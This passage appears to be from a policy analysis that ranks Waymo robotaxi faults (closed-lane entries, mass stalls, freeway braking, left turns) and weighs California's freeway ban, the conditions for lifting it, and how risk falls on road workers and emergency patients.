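| Question | Closed freeway lanes | Stalls that block roads | Needless braking or stopping on freeways | Unprotected left turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible outcome | Several workers killed (J) | Patients die waiting for help during a disaster (J) | Fatal pileup (J) | Fatal side-on crash (J) |
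| How often | 24 known entries in seven months (M); closures met unknown | 1,593 long stops in one day (M) | Unknown for driverless cars | Few injuries: 15 in all intersection crashes over 271 million miles (M) |
| Shared by many cars | Yes, seven entries in one day (M) | Yes, over 100 cars in Wuhan (M) | Probably (J) | Probably (J) |
| Back after repair | Yes (M) | Yes, with new triggers (M) | Unclear (J) | No known case (J) |
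| Who bears the risk | Mainly road workers, who didn't agree to it (J) | Patients and other road users, who didn't agree to it (J) | Passengers and drivers behind (J) | Passengers and oncoming drivers (J) |
| Would a driving limit remove it | Almost entirely (J) | Only with enough warning (J) | On freeways, yes (J) | At the worst junctions (J) |

Driving into closed freeway lanes should count most, because it could kill several people at once, has come back after each repair, and mostly endangers people who gain nothing from the ride. Stalls should come second. A single stall is usually minor, but mass stalls happen when emergency crews are busiest, and new triggers keep causing them.

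Freeway braking ranks third, but this is the least certain placement because nobody has published how often driverless cars brake needlessly on freeways. If the rate is high, freeway braking could rank first. Left turns rank last because Waymo has a very good record at intersections, but they might rank differently for a newer fleet.

Someone who gives more weight to frequency than to severity could reasonably rank stalls first. Stalls also become the most pressing fault while Waymo stays off freeways, and keeping the cars off certain roads won't prevent them.

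### Keeping the cars off freeways

California's freeway ban is a real-world test of restricting the operating domain instead of tolerating a fault or grounding a fleet. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV changed Waymo's deployment permit rather than suspending it. City rides continued. Waymo extended the freeway pause nationwide, but this affected only the five areas that Aguilar Prieto lists as having freeway service: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

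Taking Waymo's cars off freeways would probably cause few extra injury crashes. Suppose freeways made up a tenth of Waymo's 17 million monthly miles and human drivers had one injury crash per million freeway miles. If human drivers took over all those miles, they would have fewer than two injury crashes a month, compared with the 50 or so extra crashes from grounding the whole fleet. Some trips would move to city streets instead, where journeys take longer and crashes are more common per mile, but Waymo's record there is strong.

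Restricting where a car can drive creates its own problems, because the car must obey the limit even when a routing error or a road closure pushes it toward the edge of its permitted area. In Miami, a Waymo obeyed its limit by stopping diagonally across an on-ramp. Koopman and Widen argue that a definition of safety has to cover how a car enforces its own limits and what it does when events force it outside them.

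A ban can also keep a company from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must show its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The company plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car. If the California order covers testing, as KQED reports, those tests would have to happen in other states, where closures may look different.

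The conditions for lifting the ban matter most. Waymo had already restricted its freeway driving twice in 2026, and its cars entered closed lanes again after each return. Neither the DMV nor Waymo has published a numerical standard for success this time. One possible test is 3,000 varied closures without an entry, which would put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. Waymo could use supervised cars for many of those closures, as long as it counted every time a specialist had to step in. To judge whether 1 in 1,000 was good enough, the DMV would also need to know how often human drivers enter closed lanes.

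Faults that aren't tied to one kind of road need a different kind of limit. Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service before the November storm, which restricted when its cars could drive rather than where. A company can also route its cars around a few dangerous left turns. But school buses stop on ordinary streets all over a city, so a limit strict enough to avoid them would remove much of the service on school days.

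### Vivid incidents and overlooked victims

Some advocates think people give individual robotaxi mistakes far too much weight. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* points out that human drivers run red lights and fall asleep at the wheel all the time, while a robotaxi's mistake "becomes a referendum on the future of the technology." It cites an early federal estimate of 36,640 road deaths in the United States in 2025, or about 100 a day, few of which make national news.

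A fleet's size also makes it look worse. Waymo's cars drive about as far as 15,000 average Americans. If 15,000 people had together entered closed lanes 24 times in seven months, hardly anyone would have noticed, and most of those drivers would have kept their licenses. But because Waymo's cars share software, one car's mistake suggests that others may make it too. That justifies a faster response than a similar number of human mistakes would, though it doesn't show that the cars are more dangerous overall.

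But an average can conceal a shift of risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen cite a 2020 European Commission report for the principle that no category of road user should face more danger, even if total harm falls. Waymo's published record shows no such shift onto pedestrians or cyclists, but its main categories don't count road workers or children separately, and they leave out patients in delayed ambulances. If the hypothetical fleet killed one road worker a year, the number of people hurt would rise by about 1%, too little to notice in the total.

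Better counts would help with both worries. Although its own study favored Waymo, IIHS warned in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that current data collection "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously. Before letting companies add more cars, regulators could require separate figures for road workers, children near schools and delayed emergency crews.
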